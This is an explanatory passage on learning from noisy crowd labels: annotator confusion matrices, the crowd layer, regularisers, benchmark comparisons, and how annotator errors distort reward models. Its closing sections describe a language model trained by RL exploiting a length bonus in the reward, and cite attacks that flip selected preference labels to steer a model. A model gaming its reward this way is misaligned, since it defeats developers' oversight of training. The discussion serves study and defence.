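EM is awkward to use with a deep network because every round involves more training. In *Deep Learning from Crowds*, Rodrigues and Pereira (2018) write that updating the matrices after every small batch of data leaves too little evidence about each annotator, while training the network to completion in every round is very slow. One update per pass through the data usually worked, but the best schedule varied between data sets.

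Their alternative, the *crowd layer*, removes the alternation. The network's class probabilities f(x) pass through each annotator's matrix, which converts them into probabilities for that annotator's answer:

P(annotator m answers l) = Σₖ fₖ(x) Cₘ(k, l).

The loss for a label is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives it. An annotator who skipped an item adds nothing to the loss for that item. Ordinary gradient training adjusts the network and the matrices together. After training, the company discards the matrices and keeps the network.

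Suppose the network gives a reply the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) for harmful and harmless. An annotator, Hana, has a confusion matrix with rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.9). The chance that she answers "harmful" is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the chance of "harmless" is 0.45. If she answers "harmless", the loss is −ln 0.45 = 0.80. Without the matrix it would be −ln 0.1 = 2.30.

Hana's label also changes the network less. By Bayes' rule, the reply still has a 0.36/0.45 = 80% probability of being harmful after her answer, so training moves the network's prediction from 90% towards 80%. Ordinary training would move it towards zero, with a gradient nine times as large.

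With one label per item, the crowd layer and EM maximise the same likelihood. They differ when an item has several labels. EM multiplies the probabilities of those labels within each class before summing over the classes, so it uses the labels together to infer the item's class. The crowd layer scores each label separately. This loses some information, but Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu (2023) prove in *Deep Learning From Crowdsourced Labels* that the method doesn't need conditional independence. If Femi copies Eli's answers, each annotator's answers still follow a fixed confusion matrix, and the copying no longer makes the pair look perfect. The copied labels add less information than the same number of independent labels would.

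This does not protect against every shared mistake. If Femi and Eli both miss dangerous medical doses because their guideline didn't mention doses, their error rates depend on what the reply is about. That violates the separate assumption that an annotator's confusion matrix is the same for every item in a class.

In the original crowd layer, the numbers in the matrix are free weights, and a softmax function then turns the result into probabilities, so the matrix is not literally a confusion matrix. Rodrigues and Pereira nevertheless found that the diagonal weights closely tracked the true sensitivities and specificities of simulated annotators. Later versions use proper confusion matrices, as in Hana's example.

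Rodrigues and Pereira simulated five annotators who labelled photographs as dogs or cats. One guessed at random and another labelled 80% of the cats as dogs. The crowd layer reached 80.3% accuracy, and EM with the same network reached 80.2%. Training on labels from Dawid and Skene's method gave 76.8%, training on majority votes gave 71.4%, and training on the true labels gave 84.9%. The improvement evidently came from joint training, which the crowd layer and EM share, and the crowd layer's advantage over EM was convenience.

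### Errors that move between classifier and matrices

The loss depends only on the product of the classifier's predictions and the matrices. Different pairs can give the same product. Suppose Ana and Hana label a large number of replies, and consider two explanations of their answers:

| | Classifier's probability of harm, harmful replies | Classifier's probability of harm, harmless replies | Ana's sensitivity and specificity | Hana's sensitivity and specificity |
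|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 100% | 0% | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.60, 0.90 |
| Explanation B | 90% | 10% | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.66, 0.96 |

Under both explanations, Ana flags 90% of harmful replies and 10% of harmless ones, and Hana flags 60% and 10%. The explanations fit the labels equally well, however many the company buys. Explanation B accounts for Ana's errors by making the classifier's predictions uncertain, even for replies that are perfectly clear.

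In general, for a prediction f and a matrix C,

f C = (f Q)(Q⁻¹ C)

for any invertible matrix Q. Whenever both factors on the right are still valid probabilities, they are a rival explanation. An extreme case arises when Ben is the only annotator. A network that imitates Ben, leniency included, fits his labels perfectly if his matrix says that he never errs.

Rodrigues and Pereira start every matrix at the identity, which treats each annotator as perfect until training adjusts the matrix. This worked best in their experiments, but the starting point only influences which explanation of the labels training finds. They also report that problems began when they made the layer more flexible than one matrix per annotator.

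Some data rule out the alternative explanations. For example, if Hana's specificity were 0.95, explanation B would require her to flag harmless replies with a negative probability. Ibrahim and colleagues prove that the plain loss recovers the classifier and the matrices, apart from a possible swap of classes, under two main conditions. Each class needs an annotator who recognises it almost perfectly, and some items that almost certainly belong to it, known as *anchor points*. A company can probably find clear-cut replies, but near-perfect annotators are harder to find, so researchers have looked for ways to do without them.

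### Preferring less accurate annotators

*Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* (Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) adds a penalty to the loss equal to a constant λ times the sum of the matrices' traces. A matrix's trace is the sum of its diagonal entries, so the penalty is smallest for the explanation in which the annotators are least accurate. The traces add up to 3.30 in explanation A and 3.63 in explanation B, so training results in A.

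It seems odd to assume the worst of the annotators, but there is a short proof that this can be right. Let P(k, j) be the probability that a faulty classifier predicts class j when the true class is k. To reproduce an annotator's real answers, the estimated matrix Ĉ has to satisfy

C(k, k) = Σⱼ P(k, j) Ĉ(j, k).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the entries in column k of Ĉ. If the diagonal entry is the largest in its column, the average can't exceed it, so C(k, k) ≤ Ĉ(k, k). A faulty classifier therefore never makes the annotators look less accurate than they are, and usually makes them look more accurate, so the trace of Ĉ is smallest when the classifier is right.

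The step about the largest entry is the method's main assumption, and it has to hold only for the average of all the annotators' matrices. In that average, each answer must be more common on items of its own class than on items of any other class. With two classes, this means average sensitivity plus average specificity must exceed 1, so the method can tolerate a few malicious annotators. When Tanno and colleagues simulated annotators who confused pairs of handwritten digits, the assumption held at an average accuracy of 30% but failed at 25%, and the classifier's accuracy fell steeply.

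The proof also assumes that every item has one correct class, which Tanno and colleagues acknowledge is false for truly ambiguous images. Suppose every reply's real probability of being harmful lies between 10% and 90%. The penalty would then make the classifier overconfident by stretching its predictions to cover 0% to 100%, and to compensate, it would unfairly lower Ana's estimated accuracy from 90% to 82%.

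In a test with ten classes of photographs, four simulated annotators were right 45% of the time on average, and one of them had learned the wrong names for the classes. The penalty roughly halved the error in the estimated confusion matrices but raised the classifier's accuracy by only about one percentage point. The penalty therefore seems more useful to a company that wants to know which annotators are reliable than to one that only wants a good classifier. If the weight λ is so large that the penalty outweighs the rest of the loss, the estimated matrices become too diffuse.

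### Spreading out the predictions

Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) instead subtract λ ln det(F Fᵀ) from the loss, where F is a table with one column of predicted class probabilities per item. This rewards a large determinant. With two classes, the determinant is the sum, over all pairs of items, of the squared difference between their predicted probabilities of harm, so the term rewards a classifier for giving different replies different predictions. The predictions for a harmful and a harmless reply differ by 1 in explanation A and by 0.8 in explanation B, which makes B's determinant 36% smaller, so training again favors A. With more classes, the determinant measures the volume that the predictions span.

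Ibrahim and colleagues prove that this version needs no expert annotators if there are enough data and the items are varied enough. With two classes, "varied enough" still means that some replies are certainly harmful and others are certainly harmless. The volume term therefore has the same weakness as the trace penalty when every reply is borderline.

They also propose a version that spreads out the rows of the annotators' matrices instead of the predictions. This version would choose explanation B, which is right if Ana is perfect and the replies are ambiguous. The labels can't show whether this is the case, so the company has to decide whether it is more confident that the replies are clear-cut or that the annotators are near-perfect. As a rule of thumb, Ibrahim and colleagues recommend spreading out the predictions when there are many items, and the matrix rows when there are many annotators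 but few items.

In their experiments, joint training without such a term could do much worse than ordinary training on majority votes. Five weak programs acted as annotators, and each labelled a random tenth of 10,000 images of handwritten digits, so most labelled images had a single label. Ordinary training reached 83.1% accuracy, and joint training without the term reached 60.3%. Adding the term, which spreads out the predictions, raised the accuracy of joint training to 87.2%. The term also helped with human annotators, raising accuracy from 80.4% to 85.9% on LabelMe, a set of outdoor photographs that 59 people labelled.

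### One label per item

If every reply has just one label, majority voting returns that label, and Dawid and Skene's method has no agreement between annotators to measure. The EM algorithm of Raykar and colleagues also fails, even though it includes a classifier. It starts by assigning 100% probability to each reply's only label. The M-step then compares each annotator's answers with those same answers, so it estimates that every annotator is perfectly accurate. The zeros in the resulting confusion matrices stay at zero, as they did with the anaesthetists, so the classifier's predictions can't change any label.

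When each item has only one label, annotators can't be compared with one another, so Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2018), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, compare them with the network's predictions. Suppose Cleo has labelled 100 replies that nobody else saw. The network, which has learned from everyone's labels, classifies 30 of them as harmful and 70 as harmless. Cleo answered "harmful" on 24 of the 30 and 56 of the 70, which is 80% of each group, so Cleo's labels are probably worthless. The algorithm uses such rates to correct the labels, then retrains the network on them.

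The comparison is only useful if the network has not memorised Cleo's labels. If it has, its predictions on those 100 replies will match her labels and make Cleo look perfect. The company should stop training early, or use predictions from a network that was not trained on those replies.

Khetan and colleagues prove that it is better to label many items once than fewer items several times when the annotators' quality exceeds a threshold. If each annotator is right 90% of the time, 3,000 labels can cover 3,000 replies once, with 90% of the labels correct, or 1,000 replies three times, with 97.2% of the majority votes correct. Having three times as many examples can easily outweigh the extra errors. In their experiments, the algorithm also helped on ImageNet with simulated annotators and on MS-COCO, another image collection, with the original crowd's labels. However, Ibrahim and colleagues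 point out that the guarantee covers only two classes and annotators who err independently at identical rates.

Tanno and colleagues compared several methods on the ten-class photographs, first with labels from all four simulated annotators and then with one label per image. These are the classifiers' accuracies:

| Method | Four labels per image | One label per image |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix per annotator, trace penalty | 81.2% | 77.7% |
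| Matrix per annotator, no penalty | 80.3% | 76.3% |
| Khetan and colleagues | 73.3% | 56.0% |
| EM with a classifier | 70.5% | 53.4% |
| One matrix shared by all annotators | 68.8% | 59.9% |
| No model of the annotators | 52.3% | 36.0% |

With three quarters of the labels discarded, the trace method lost less than four points, while the method designed for single labels lost 17. The annotators here were extremely poor, and the comparison comes from the trace method's inventors, so Khetan and colleagues' method may do better elsewhere. Still, the table is good evidence that separate matrices matter. A single matrix for the whole crowd did much worse, because it can't distinguish the annotator who has the names wrong from the others.

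Tanno and colleagues trained a classifier on 240,000 ultrasound images of the heart, which six sonographers and two non-experts had labelled sparsely. The estimated confusion matrices separated the experts from the non-experts and showed that even experts mixed up two of the views. The researchers kept only images on which the three most experienced sonographers agreed, which probably removed the hardest cases.

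If only one annotator labels each reply, the company can't measure agreement between annotators directly, so it can't run the checks for copying and shared mistakes described earlier. Accuracy figures don't reflect this drawback. It would be sensible to give a small random share of the replies to several annotators and label the rest once.

### Error rates that depend on the item

Raykar and colleagues admit that a fixed matrix is unrealistic even for doctors, since some radiologists are better at detecting certain kinds of lesion. A matrix Cₘ(x) that depends on the item could represent an annotator who always recognises threats but misses dangerous medical doses. The company could then trust Ben's "harmless" label when the item is a possible threat and ignore it when the item is about a medical dose.

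Without further assumptions, such a model can fit any set of answers, so a good fit doesn't show that the classifier is right. Suppose that 70% of annotators call replies about a certain dose harmless. The replies may be harmless and 30% of annotators overcautious, or the replies may be harmful and 70% of annotators ignorant of the danger. Formally, we can set every row of Cₘ(x) to annotator m's answer frequencies on x. The product f(x)Cₘ(x) then equals those frequencies whatever the classifier predicts.

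There are also far too many numbers to estimate. Li, Xia and colleagues (2023) write in *Transferring Annotator- and Instance-dependent Transition Matrix for Learning from Crowds* that each label needs at least one K × K matrix. With ten classes and 10,000 images labelled three times each, that means estimating 3 million numbers from 30,000 labels.

Every practical method therefore restricts how the matrices can vary. The survey by Ibrahim and colleagues describes a method in which a second network produces a matrix for each annotator and item, and the trace penalty applies to every matrix. CoNAL, as Li and colleagues describe it, splits the errors into a pattern shared by all annotators and a separate one for each. *Label Correction of Crowdsourced Noisy Annotations with an Instance-Dependent Noise Transition Model* (Guo, Wang and Yi, 2023) describes a method that picks out items whose class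 is nearly certain, learns from them how errors depend on the item, and then uses the result to correct the other labels.

Li and colleagues also start with near-certain items, but they train one network on all the annotators' labels to predict the crowd's typical errors on an item. They then adjust only its last layer for each annotator and correct each annotator's version using those of similar annotators. This helps with annotators who have labelled few items, provided that similar annotators find the same things confusing. Methods that learn from near-certain items share the risk that errors on easy items may be a poor guide to errors on hard ones.

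Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu (2024), in *Noisy Label Learning with Instance-Dependent Outliers*, make the simpler assumption that annotators follow fixed confusion matrices on all but a few items. Their method, COINNet, adds a separate offset to each annotator's answer probabilities on each item. Training uses the volume term and a penalty that keeps most offsets near zero. The penalty favors a few large exceptions over many small ones, because an offset of size s adds s^0.4 to it. One offset of size 1 therefore adds 1, while ten of size 0.1 add about 4.

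Nguyen and colleagues prove that this can't work with a single annotator. Suppose Ana has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. If a reply is harmful with probability q, she flags it with probability 0.1 + 0.8q. Any rate between 10% and 90% matches some value of q, so her flags alone can't show that a reply in that range is exceptional. Ben flags the same reply with probability 0.05 + 0.55q. If Ana flags replies of a certain kind half the time, q must be 0.5, and Ben should flag about 33% of them. If he flags only 5%, something about these replies affects the two annotators differently. Each new annotator adds another check. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022) study matrices that vary freely with the item in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, and Nguyen and colleagues cite them as recommending at least three noisy labels.

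The offsets improve accuracy a lot on some datasets and very little on others. The closest comparison is with the 2023 method that spreads out the predictions, which has the same volume term but no offsets. Adding the offsets raised accuracy from 87.2% to 92.1% on CIFAR-10N and from 80.5% to 93.7% on a set of ImageNet photographs where 43% of the labels were wrong, but made almost no difference on LabelMe (87.2% and 87.6%). The images with large offsets tended to be blurred or cluttered, as one would expect. For every method, Nguyen and colleagues tried all ways of matching the learned classes to the real ones and reported the best score, so the scores don't show whether a method failed to tell which class is which. In part of the 2025 benchmark by Herde and colleagues, COINNet, the crowd layer and the trace penalty scored close to majority voting.

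Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that exceptions may not be rare, since in principle every label could depend on the item. The method also detects only errors that disturb the usual relation between annotators, which is a bigger problem for a harm filter. Suppose a kind of harm is so subtle that Ana flags it 10% of the time and Ben 5%. They flag harmless replies at the same rates, so the offsets stay at zero and the classifier learns that these harmful replies are safe.

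## Measured results of voting and confusion matrices

Researchers compare these methods either by counting how many of the recovered labels match reference answers or by training a classifier on the labels and testing it on new items. The two comparisons can give different results, because a classifier is often more accurate than the labels it learned from. In one collection of photographs described below, 24% of the training labels were wrong, but a network trained on them misclassified only 14% of new photographs.

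### Accuracy of the recovered labels

In their 2019 paper, Ibrahim and colleagues compared several methods on labels bought from Mechanical Turk workers. These are the shares of wrong labels on three data sets:

| Data set | Task | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene with EM | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | judging documents | 34.85% | 30.02% | 14% |
| Bluebird | telling two bird species apart | 21.29% | 12.03% | 43% |
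| RTE | deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 10.31% | 7.25% | 30% |

On Bluebird, the improvement is ten photographs out of 108. Each photograph has 39 labels, so random mistakes should mostly cancel out. The 23 photographs that the majority got wrong are probably ones that most people misread. Confusion matrices can help in such cases if some annotators are consistently better at telling the species apart. The TREC documents have fewer than five labels each on average, and 30% of their labels were still wrong after the correction.

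Some methods that weight annotators do far worse than voting. One of them got 49.12% of the RTE labels wrong, about as many as tossing a coin would. Ibrahim and colleagues note in their survey that the weights are hard to estimate accurately, and a plain vote needs no such estimates. When annotators tag individual words in a text, Dawid and Skene's method gives little or no gain.

### Accuracy of the trained classifier

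Most comparisons of trained classifiers come from papers that introduce a new method. Chu, Ma and Wang (2021), in *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions*, tested CoNAL, which separates the crowd's shared errors from each annotator's own, against eight other methods. They used the LabelMe photographs and a collection of songs that annotators had sorted into ten genres. These are some of the classifiers' accuracies:

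| Method | LabelMe | Songs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 79.8% | 72.5% |
| Labels from GLAD | 83.1% | 77.8% |
| Trace penalty | 82.8% | 79.1% |
| Crowd layer | 83.3% | 81.5% |
| EM with a classifier | 84.8% | 81.9% |
| Max-MIG | 85.3% | 81.4% |
| CoNAL | 87.1% | 84.1% |

Max-MIG trains the classifier alongside a second network that combines the labels. Every alternative outperformed voting, by 2 to 7 points on LabelMe and 3 to 12 points on the songs.

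The evidence that CoNAL is better than the other joint methods is much weaker. Its loss includes a term that pushes the shared confusion matrix and the individual ones apart. Without this term, CoNAL scored 85.7% on LabelMe and 82.1% on the songs, almost level with the best of its rivals. Chu and colleagues tried three strengths for the term, and the accuracies in the table are from the one that worked best. There were also only 300 test songs, so CoNAL's two-point lead over EM is about six songs. The paper's margins of error, around half a point, cover only the variation between repeated training runs, not the chance involved in which songs were in the test.

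### Thirteen methods on human labels

Herde and colleagues set out to make a fairer comparison. Their benchmark, crowd-hpo, uses no simulated annotators. It covers voting, the two-stage version of Dawid and Skene's method and 11 joint methods, on five collections that people had labelled:

| Collection | Classes | Annotators | Labels per item | Single labels wrong | Voted labels wrong | Labels per annotator and class |
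|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Songs | 10 | 44 | 4.2 | 44.0% | 30.3% | 7 |
| Scenes (LabelMe) | 8 | 59 | 2.5 | 26.0% | 23.7% | 5 |
| Look-alike animals | 15 | 20 | 5.0 | 32.7% | 19.3% | 175 |
| News articles | 8 | 38 | 3.0 | 40.4% | 35.5% | 18 |
| Film-review sentences | 2 | 203 | 5.5 | 20.9% | 11.0% | 41 |

The last column is a rough average that assumes equally common classes.

Voting removes about half of the errors on the film reviews but only a tenth on the scenes, which have too few labels each for the errors to cancel. If the five annotators of each film-review sentence made mistakes independently, each with a 20.9% chance of being wrong on every sentence, only about 6.5% of the majority votes would be wrong. The actual figure is 11%, probably because the mistakes are concentrated on certain sentences, either because those sentences are hard or because annotators find one class harder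 than the other.

Herde and colleagues made seven versions of each collection. One keeps all the labels. Three keep one, two or a varying number of labels per item, chosen at random. The other three keep the same numbers of labels but choose wrong ones first where an item has any. The wrong labels in these "worst" versions are all mistakes that annotators made, but they make up a much larger share of the labels than in the original collection.

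For the photographs and film reviews, the classifier was a small network on top of a large pretrained one that stayed fixed. The songs and news articles were available only as lists of numbers, so the small network took the numbers directly. For each method, Herde and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. They tested each combination five times by training a classifier on four fifths of the items and checking it on the rest. They then trained with the chosen combination from five random starts, which brought the total to 116,025 training runs.

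Majority voting had the worst average rank of the 13 methods, regardless of how the researchers chose the settings. The two-stage Dawid–Skene method ranked above it, even though the two are identical on the ten versions with a single label per item. COINNet, annot-mix and the volume method that spreads out the predictions ranked well most consistently. Annot-mix comes from Herde's own group. It also blends training examples with one another, a general defence against memorising wrong labels. The classifier trained on votes didn't have this defence, so part of annot-mix's advantage may not come from modelling annotators.

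The ranking is also less broad than 35 data sets would suggest, because the seven versions of each collection share the same items and mostly the same annotators. Fifteen of the 35 versions are "worst" ones, so the ranking favors methods that handle very bad labels well more than it would with the original crowds.

### The size of the gaps

The full results show how large the differences between methods are, which an average rank does not. This table gives the classifiers' error rates on five of the versions, with settings chosen using only the crowd's labels. The last column is for a network trained on the true labels.

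| Version | Voted labels wrong | Majority vote | Two-stage Dawid–Skene | Crowd layer | Trace penalty | Volume method | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Songs, one random label | 47.1% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 38.7% | 39.0% | 37.1% | 18.7% |
| Scenes, one random label | 23.9% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% | 15.3% | 6.3% |
| Scenes, two worst labels | 30.1% | 17.4% | 21.4% | 17.7% | 17.7% | 16.6% | 6.4% |
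| Animals, two worst labels | 62.2% | 52.8% | 46.3% | 56.6% | 48.3% | 49.8% | 11.1% |
| Animals, varying number of worst labels | 46.9% | 34.1% | 29.1% | 43.1% | 21.2% | 23.2% | 10.7% |

On the scenes with one random label, voting beat eight of the 11 joint methods, mostly by about a percentage point. The best joint method had an error rate of 13.1%, 1.4 points lower than voting. On the animals with a varying number of labels, COINNet cut the error rate from 34.1% to 20.1%. Voting thus ranked last because it did much worse on some versions, while on others the differences were small and sometimes in its favour. Even the best methods are much less accurate than a network trained on true labels.

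CoNAL's lead over voting mostly disappears in this benchmark. Chu and colleagues reported a seven-point lead on LabelMe, but here both methods had 14.5% errors on the scenes with one random label, and CoNAL did slightly worse than voting with the two worst labels (19.0% against 17.4%). Neither version of LabelMe is the full set they used, so this is not an exact replication.

A better pretrained network can matter as much as a model of the annotators. Chu and colleagues trained a classifier built on an older image network on majority votes, and it correctly labeled 79.8% of LabelMe test photographs. With a newer pretrained network, Herde and colleagues reached 85.5% using one random label per photograph and no annotator model. That is slightly better than the best method in the earlier comparison other than CoNAL. The experiments differed in other ways too, but a company with a weak classifier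 should probably improve it before working on its annotator model.

Results on CIFAR-10N are also hard to compare across papers, because the networks and training procedures differ. Wei and colleagues trained an ordinary network on majority votes, and it did better than the volume method did in tests by Nguyen and colleagues, but worse than COINNet. We can't tell from these results how much the annotator model contributed.

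### When confusion matrices help

The number of labels per annotator seems to matter a great deal. The scenes and the animals with the two worst labels both have two labels per item, but Dawid and Skene's method increased the error rate by four percentage points on the scenes and reduced it by more than six on the animals. The 59 people who labelled the scenes supplied about 34 labels each, or four per class, which is too few to estimate a confusion matrix with eight rows. The 20 people who labelled the animals supplied over 1,000 labels each, or 70 per class. The increase on the scenes is partly due to unlucky settings. Another way of choosing them gave an error rate of 17.7%, which is still no better than voting.

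When an item has two labels that differ, a majority vote can only break the tie at random, while Dawid and Skene's method can follow the better annotator. With many labels per item, random errors cancel out in the vote, so confusion matrices can help only if the errors are systematic, as they probably are on Bluebird.

Differences in skill also matter, and the songs may be an example. Chu and colleagues report a mean annotator accuracy of 73%, while Herde and colleagues count 44% of the labels as wrong, which leaves 56% correct. The two figures are compatible if the first averages over people and the second over labels. In that case, the annotators who labelled the most songs tended to be less accurate. That would suit an annotator model, because those people's errors do the most damage and are the easiest to estimate. It would also help explain why Chu and colleagues found larger gains over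 voting on the songs than on LabelMe.

A full confusion matrix has an advantage over a single weight per annotator when annotators are biased towards particular classes. On LabelMe, annotators often labelled open country as forest. CoNAL classified 67% of the "open country" photographs correctly, compared with 54% for Max-MIG, the best of the other methods.

These explanations are partly guesswork. Herde and colleagues averaged over all 35 versions and acknowledge that they did not analyse how the noise level or the number of labels per item affects the ranking. No experiment here varies one of these factors alone.

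### Choosing settings without correct answers

Researchers usually keep default values for the learning rate, the length of training and the strength of any penalty, or pick the values that work best on items with true labels. A company that buys labels from a crowd often has no such items. Herde and colleagues reviewed 15 earlier studies and found that none had systematically tuned its methods using only the crowd's labels.

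The choice can matter more than the method. On the scenes with one random label, these were the error rates of the classifier trained on majority votes:

| How the settings were chosen | Wrong on new photographs |
|---|---|
| Tuned for a network trained on true labels | 21.4% |
| Default values | 18.5% |
| Tuned on the crowd's labels | 14.5% |

The first and last rows differ by seven points, five times the gap between voting and the best joint method on the same data. Settings tuned on true labels did worst, probably because a network can train longer or more aggressively when there are no wrong labels to memorise. Carefully tuning a proposed method while leaving voting at such settings will exaggerate the benefit of modelling annotators.

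A classifier's settings can be tuned on labels that are often wrong. The simplest approach is to hold back some items and choose the settings whose classifier agrees most often with the majority vote on them. Suppose the votes are wrong 20% of the time in both classes, and a classifier's errors are unrelated to the errors in the votes. A classifier that is right 90% of the time then agrees with 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the votes, and one that is right 80% of the time agrees with 68%. The better classifier still agrees more often, though the gap shrinks from ten points to six.

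That reasoning fails if the crowd's errors follow a pattern that the classifier can learn. If most annotators miss a certain kind of subtle harm, a filter that also misses it will agree with the votes more often than one that catches it, so tuning will favour the worse filter. Detecting this problem requires items with trustworthy labels.

Herde and colleagues also tried choosing the settings that best predict each annotator's answers, and giving more weight to annotators the method estimates to be accurate. Tuning on true labels gave the best average rank, but the approaches that used only the crowd's labels came fairly close, and all of them beat the default settings. Averaging the rankings from several approaches was a robust choice.

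Relying on a method's own accuracy estimates can greatly increase its error rate. On the animals with a varying number of worst labels, the trace penalty's error rate was 21.2% under two of the approaches and 70.8% under one that relied more heavily on those estimates. If training has led the method to give more weight to the wrong annotators, any check based on its estimates will also rely on their labels.

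The ranking of the methods also changes with the settings. On the full set of news articles, the crowd layer ranked first with default settings but only fifth after tuning on true labels. MaDL, an earlier method from Herde's group that can adjust each annotator's error rates to the item, rose from ninth to first. The trace penalty also ranked poorly with default settings and much better after tuning. A ranking based on default settings is therefore of little use to a company choosing a method.

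Results can vary widely between runs even with good settings. On the full LabelMe set, the volume method had an average error rate of 26.6% over five runs under some of the tuning approaches, with a standard deviation of 35.3 points. These figures are consistent with four runs at about 11% error and one at about 90%, which is as bad as guessing among eight classes. A company that trains only once could get a failed run, so it should compare the classifier's predictions with the majority votes before using the classifier.

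### Simulated annotators and disputed references

Of the 15 studies that Herde and colleagues reviewed, 14 used simulated annotators, and nine used at most two sets of human labels. Simulations let researchers vary one factor at a time, but the simulated annotators often make errors in the way the tested model assumes. Chu and colleagues, for example, gave 30 simulated annotators a shared confusion matrix and an individual one each, and chose between the two with the same formula that CoNAL uses. CoNAL did best whenever the annotators shared errors, and its results were not significantly different from those of the other methods when they didn't. The experiment shows that CoNAL can find the structure it assumes, but it doesn't test whether real crowds have that structure.

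In data from real crowds, Chu and colleagues report that 61% of LabelMe annotators mislabelled "street" as "inside city", and 64% of those labelling songs mislabelled metal as rock. These percentages suggest, but don't establish, their conclusion that annotators' mistakes are not independent, because annotators who work independently can still have similar confusion matrices.

The same examples raise doubts about the reference labels. Metal is usually considered a kind of rock, and a photograph of a city street could reasonably go in either category. An annotator who chooses "rock" for a song with the reference label "metal" has departed from the collection's naming scheme but hasn't necessarily misheard the song. A method's score therefore partly measures how well it reproduces the choices of whoever made the reference labels. Tuning on those labels, as Chu and colleagues did on LabelMe,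 favours settings that match these choices. A company with only the crowd's labels could not tune this way.

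## How annotators' errors reach a reward model

Preference comparisons rarely come with reference answers, so annotators' errors are hard to spot. These errors can also do more damage than wrong labels in a filter's training data, because the developer then trains another model to earn high scores from the reward model.

### One wrong judgement

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much of a medicine is safe to take. Reply A gives the correct dose in two sentences. Reply B is longer, sounds more confident and recommends a dangerous dose. Ben skims both and picks B.

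A reward model gives each reply a score r, and the Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ is the logistic curve, as before. A difference of 2.20 means 90%. The loss for one comparison is

−ln σ(r_preferred − r_rejected),

and training adjusts the network to make the average loss small. DPO relies on the same model, as Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, but the scores are implicit in the language model's own probabilities.

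Suppose the reward model already scores A 2.20 higher than B. If Ben had picked A, the loss would have been 0.11. Because he picked B, the loss is 2.30, and his label pushes on the two scores nine times as strongly as a correct label would. Balancing his mistake takes nine correct labels on such a comparison.

The push also affects other replies, because one network scores them all. It slightly raises the scores of long, confident replies and lowers those of short ones. RLHF then trains the language model on these shifted scores, while DPO trains it directly on Ben's choice.

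### Random errors shrink the margins

Suppose annotators give the wrong answer on a random 20% of comparisons, whatever the replies contain. If 90% of careful people would prefer A, the share of labels that favour A is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%.

The reward model therefore learns a margin of ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05 instead of 2.20. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a careless annotator as someone who tosses a coin on some comparisons. Tossing a coin on 40% of comparisons has the same effect as flipping 20% of the labels, because half of the tosses give the label the annotator would have chosen anyway.

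In general, a flip rate of ε moves every preference towards 50% by the same proportion, so a gap of 40 points becomes a gap of 40 × (1 − 2ε). As long as ε is below one half, the better reply stays ahead. With enough data the ranking survives, but the sizes of the margins don't:

| Real preference | Share of labels with 20% flipped | Real margin | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
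| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Developers usually penalise the language model for moving far from its starting point, and smaller margins count for less against that penalty. Lowering the penalty can offset this on average, but it can't restore the proportions between margins. The margin for a fault that 99% of people reject should be about four times the margin for one that 75% reject. In the last column it is only about twice as large, so training does too little to discourage the worst replies.

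Flips also make labels less informative. For close comparisons, the number of labels needed to identify the better reply grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 20%, the factor is 2.8. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the 321,600 comparisons in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public data set, are noisy. If those were all random flips, the factor would be about 20.

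### A shared taste becomes part of the reward

Now suppose annotators recognise accuracy but also like long answers. When two replies are equally long, the accurate one's appeal is 1.10 higher than the inaccurate one's, so 75% of annotators choose it. Each extra 100 words adds 0.5 to a reply's appeal. If the inaccurate reply is 300 words longer, its appeal is higher by 1.5 − 1.1 = 0.4, and 60% of annotators choose it.

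The Bradley–Terry model fits these choices perfectly by including a bonus for length in the reward. More labels from the same annotators would only make the estimate of that bonus more precise. Majority voting would make the labels worse, since the majority of 25 such annotators would pick the inaccurate reply 85% of the time.

Reinforcement learning then rewards the language model for exploiting the bonus. Adding 500 words earns 2.5 points and is easier than replacing an inaccurate reply with an accurate one, which earns 1.10. The replies may soon be longer than any that annotators compared, and the reward model then has no data showing where the bonus should end.

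Random errors in a limited data set can also give a reward model accidental quirks that optimisation can exploit. Anthropic's researchers checked for these in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They trained two reward models on separate halves of the comparisons, optimised a language model against one and scored it with the other. Accidental quirks should differ between the halves, so the second model's score should expose them. The check would miss a preference that all the annotators share, because it would appear in both halves.

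Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, although the instructions told them that "lying isn't helpful". The researchers hadn't expected the workers to check many facts.

Companies can also introduce a preference through their instructions to annotators. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives an example from OpenAI's InstructGPT. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say, then listed several possible outcomes. The researchers suspected that the model hedged partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows.

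In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report results on RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests how well reward models separate substance from style. Its hard comparisons set a correct answer in a plain style against a wrong one in a more elaborate style. An earlier reward model with 27 billion parameters chose correctly on 88.9% of the easy comparisons, where style favours the correct answer, but on only 42.1% of the hard ones, so style outweighed correctness in most of them.

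The flip rate alone therefore doesn't predict the damage well. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes attacks that steer a model towards a chosen behaviour by flipping only a small, selected set of comparisons.

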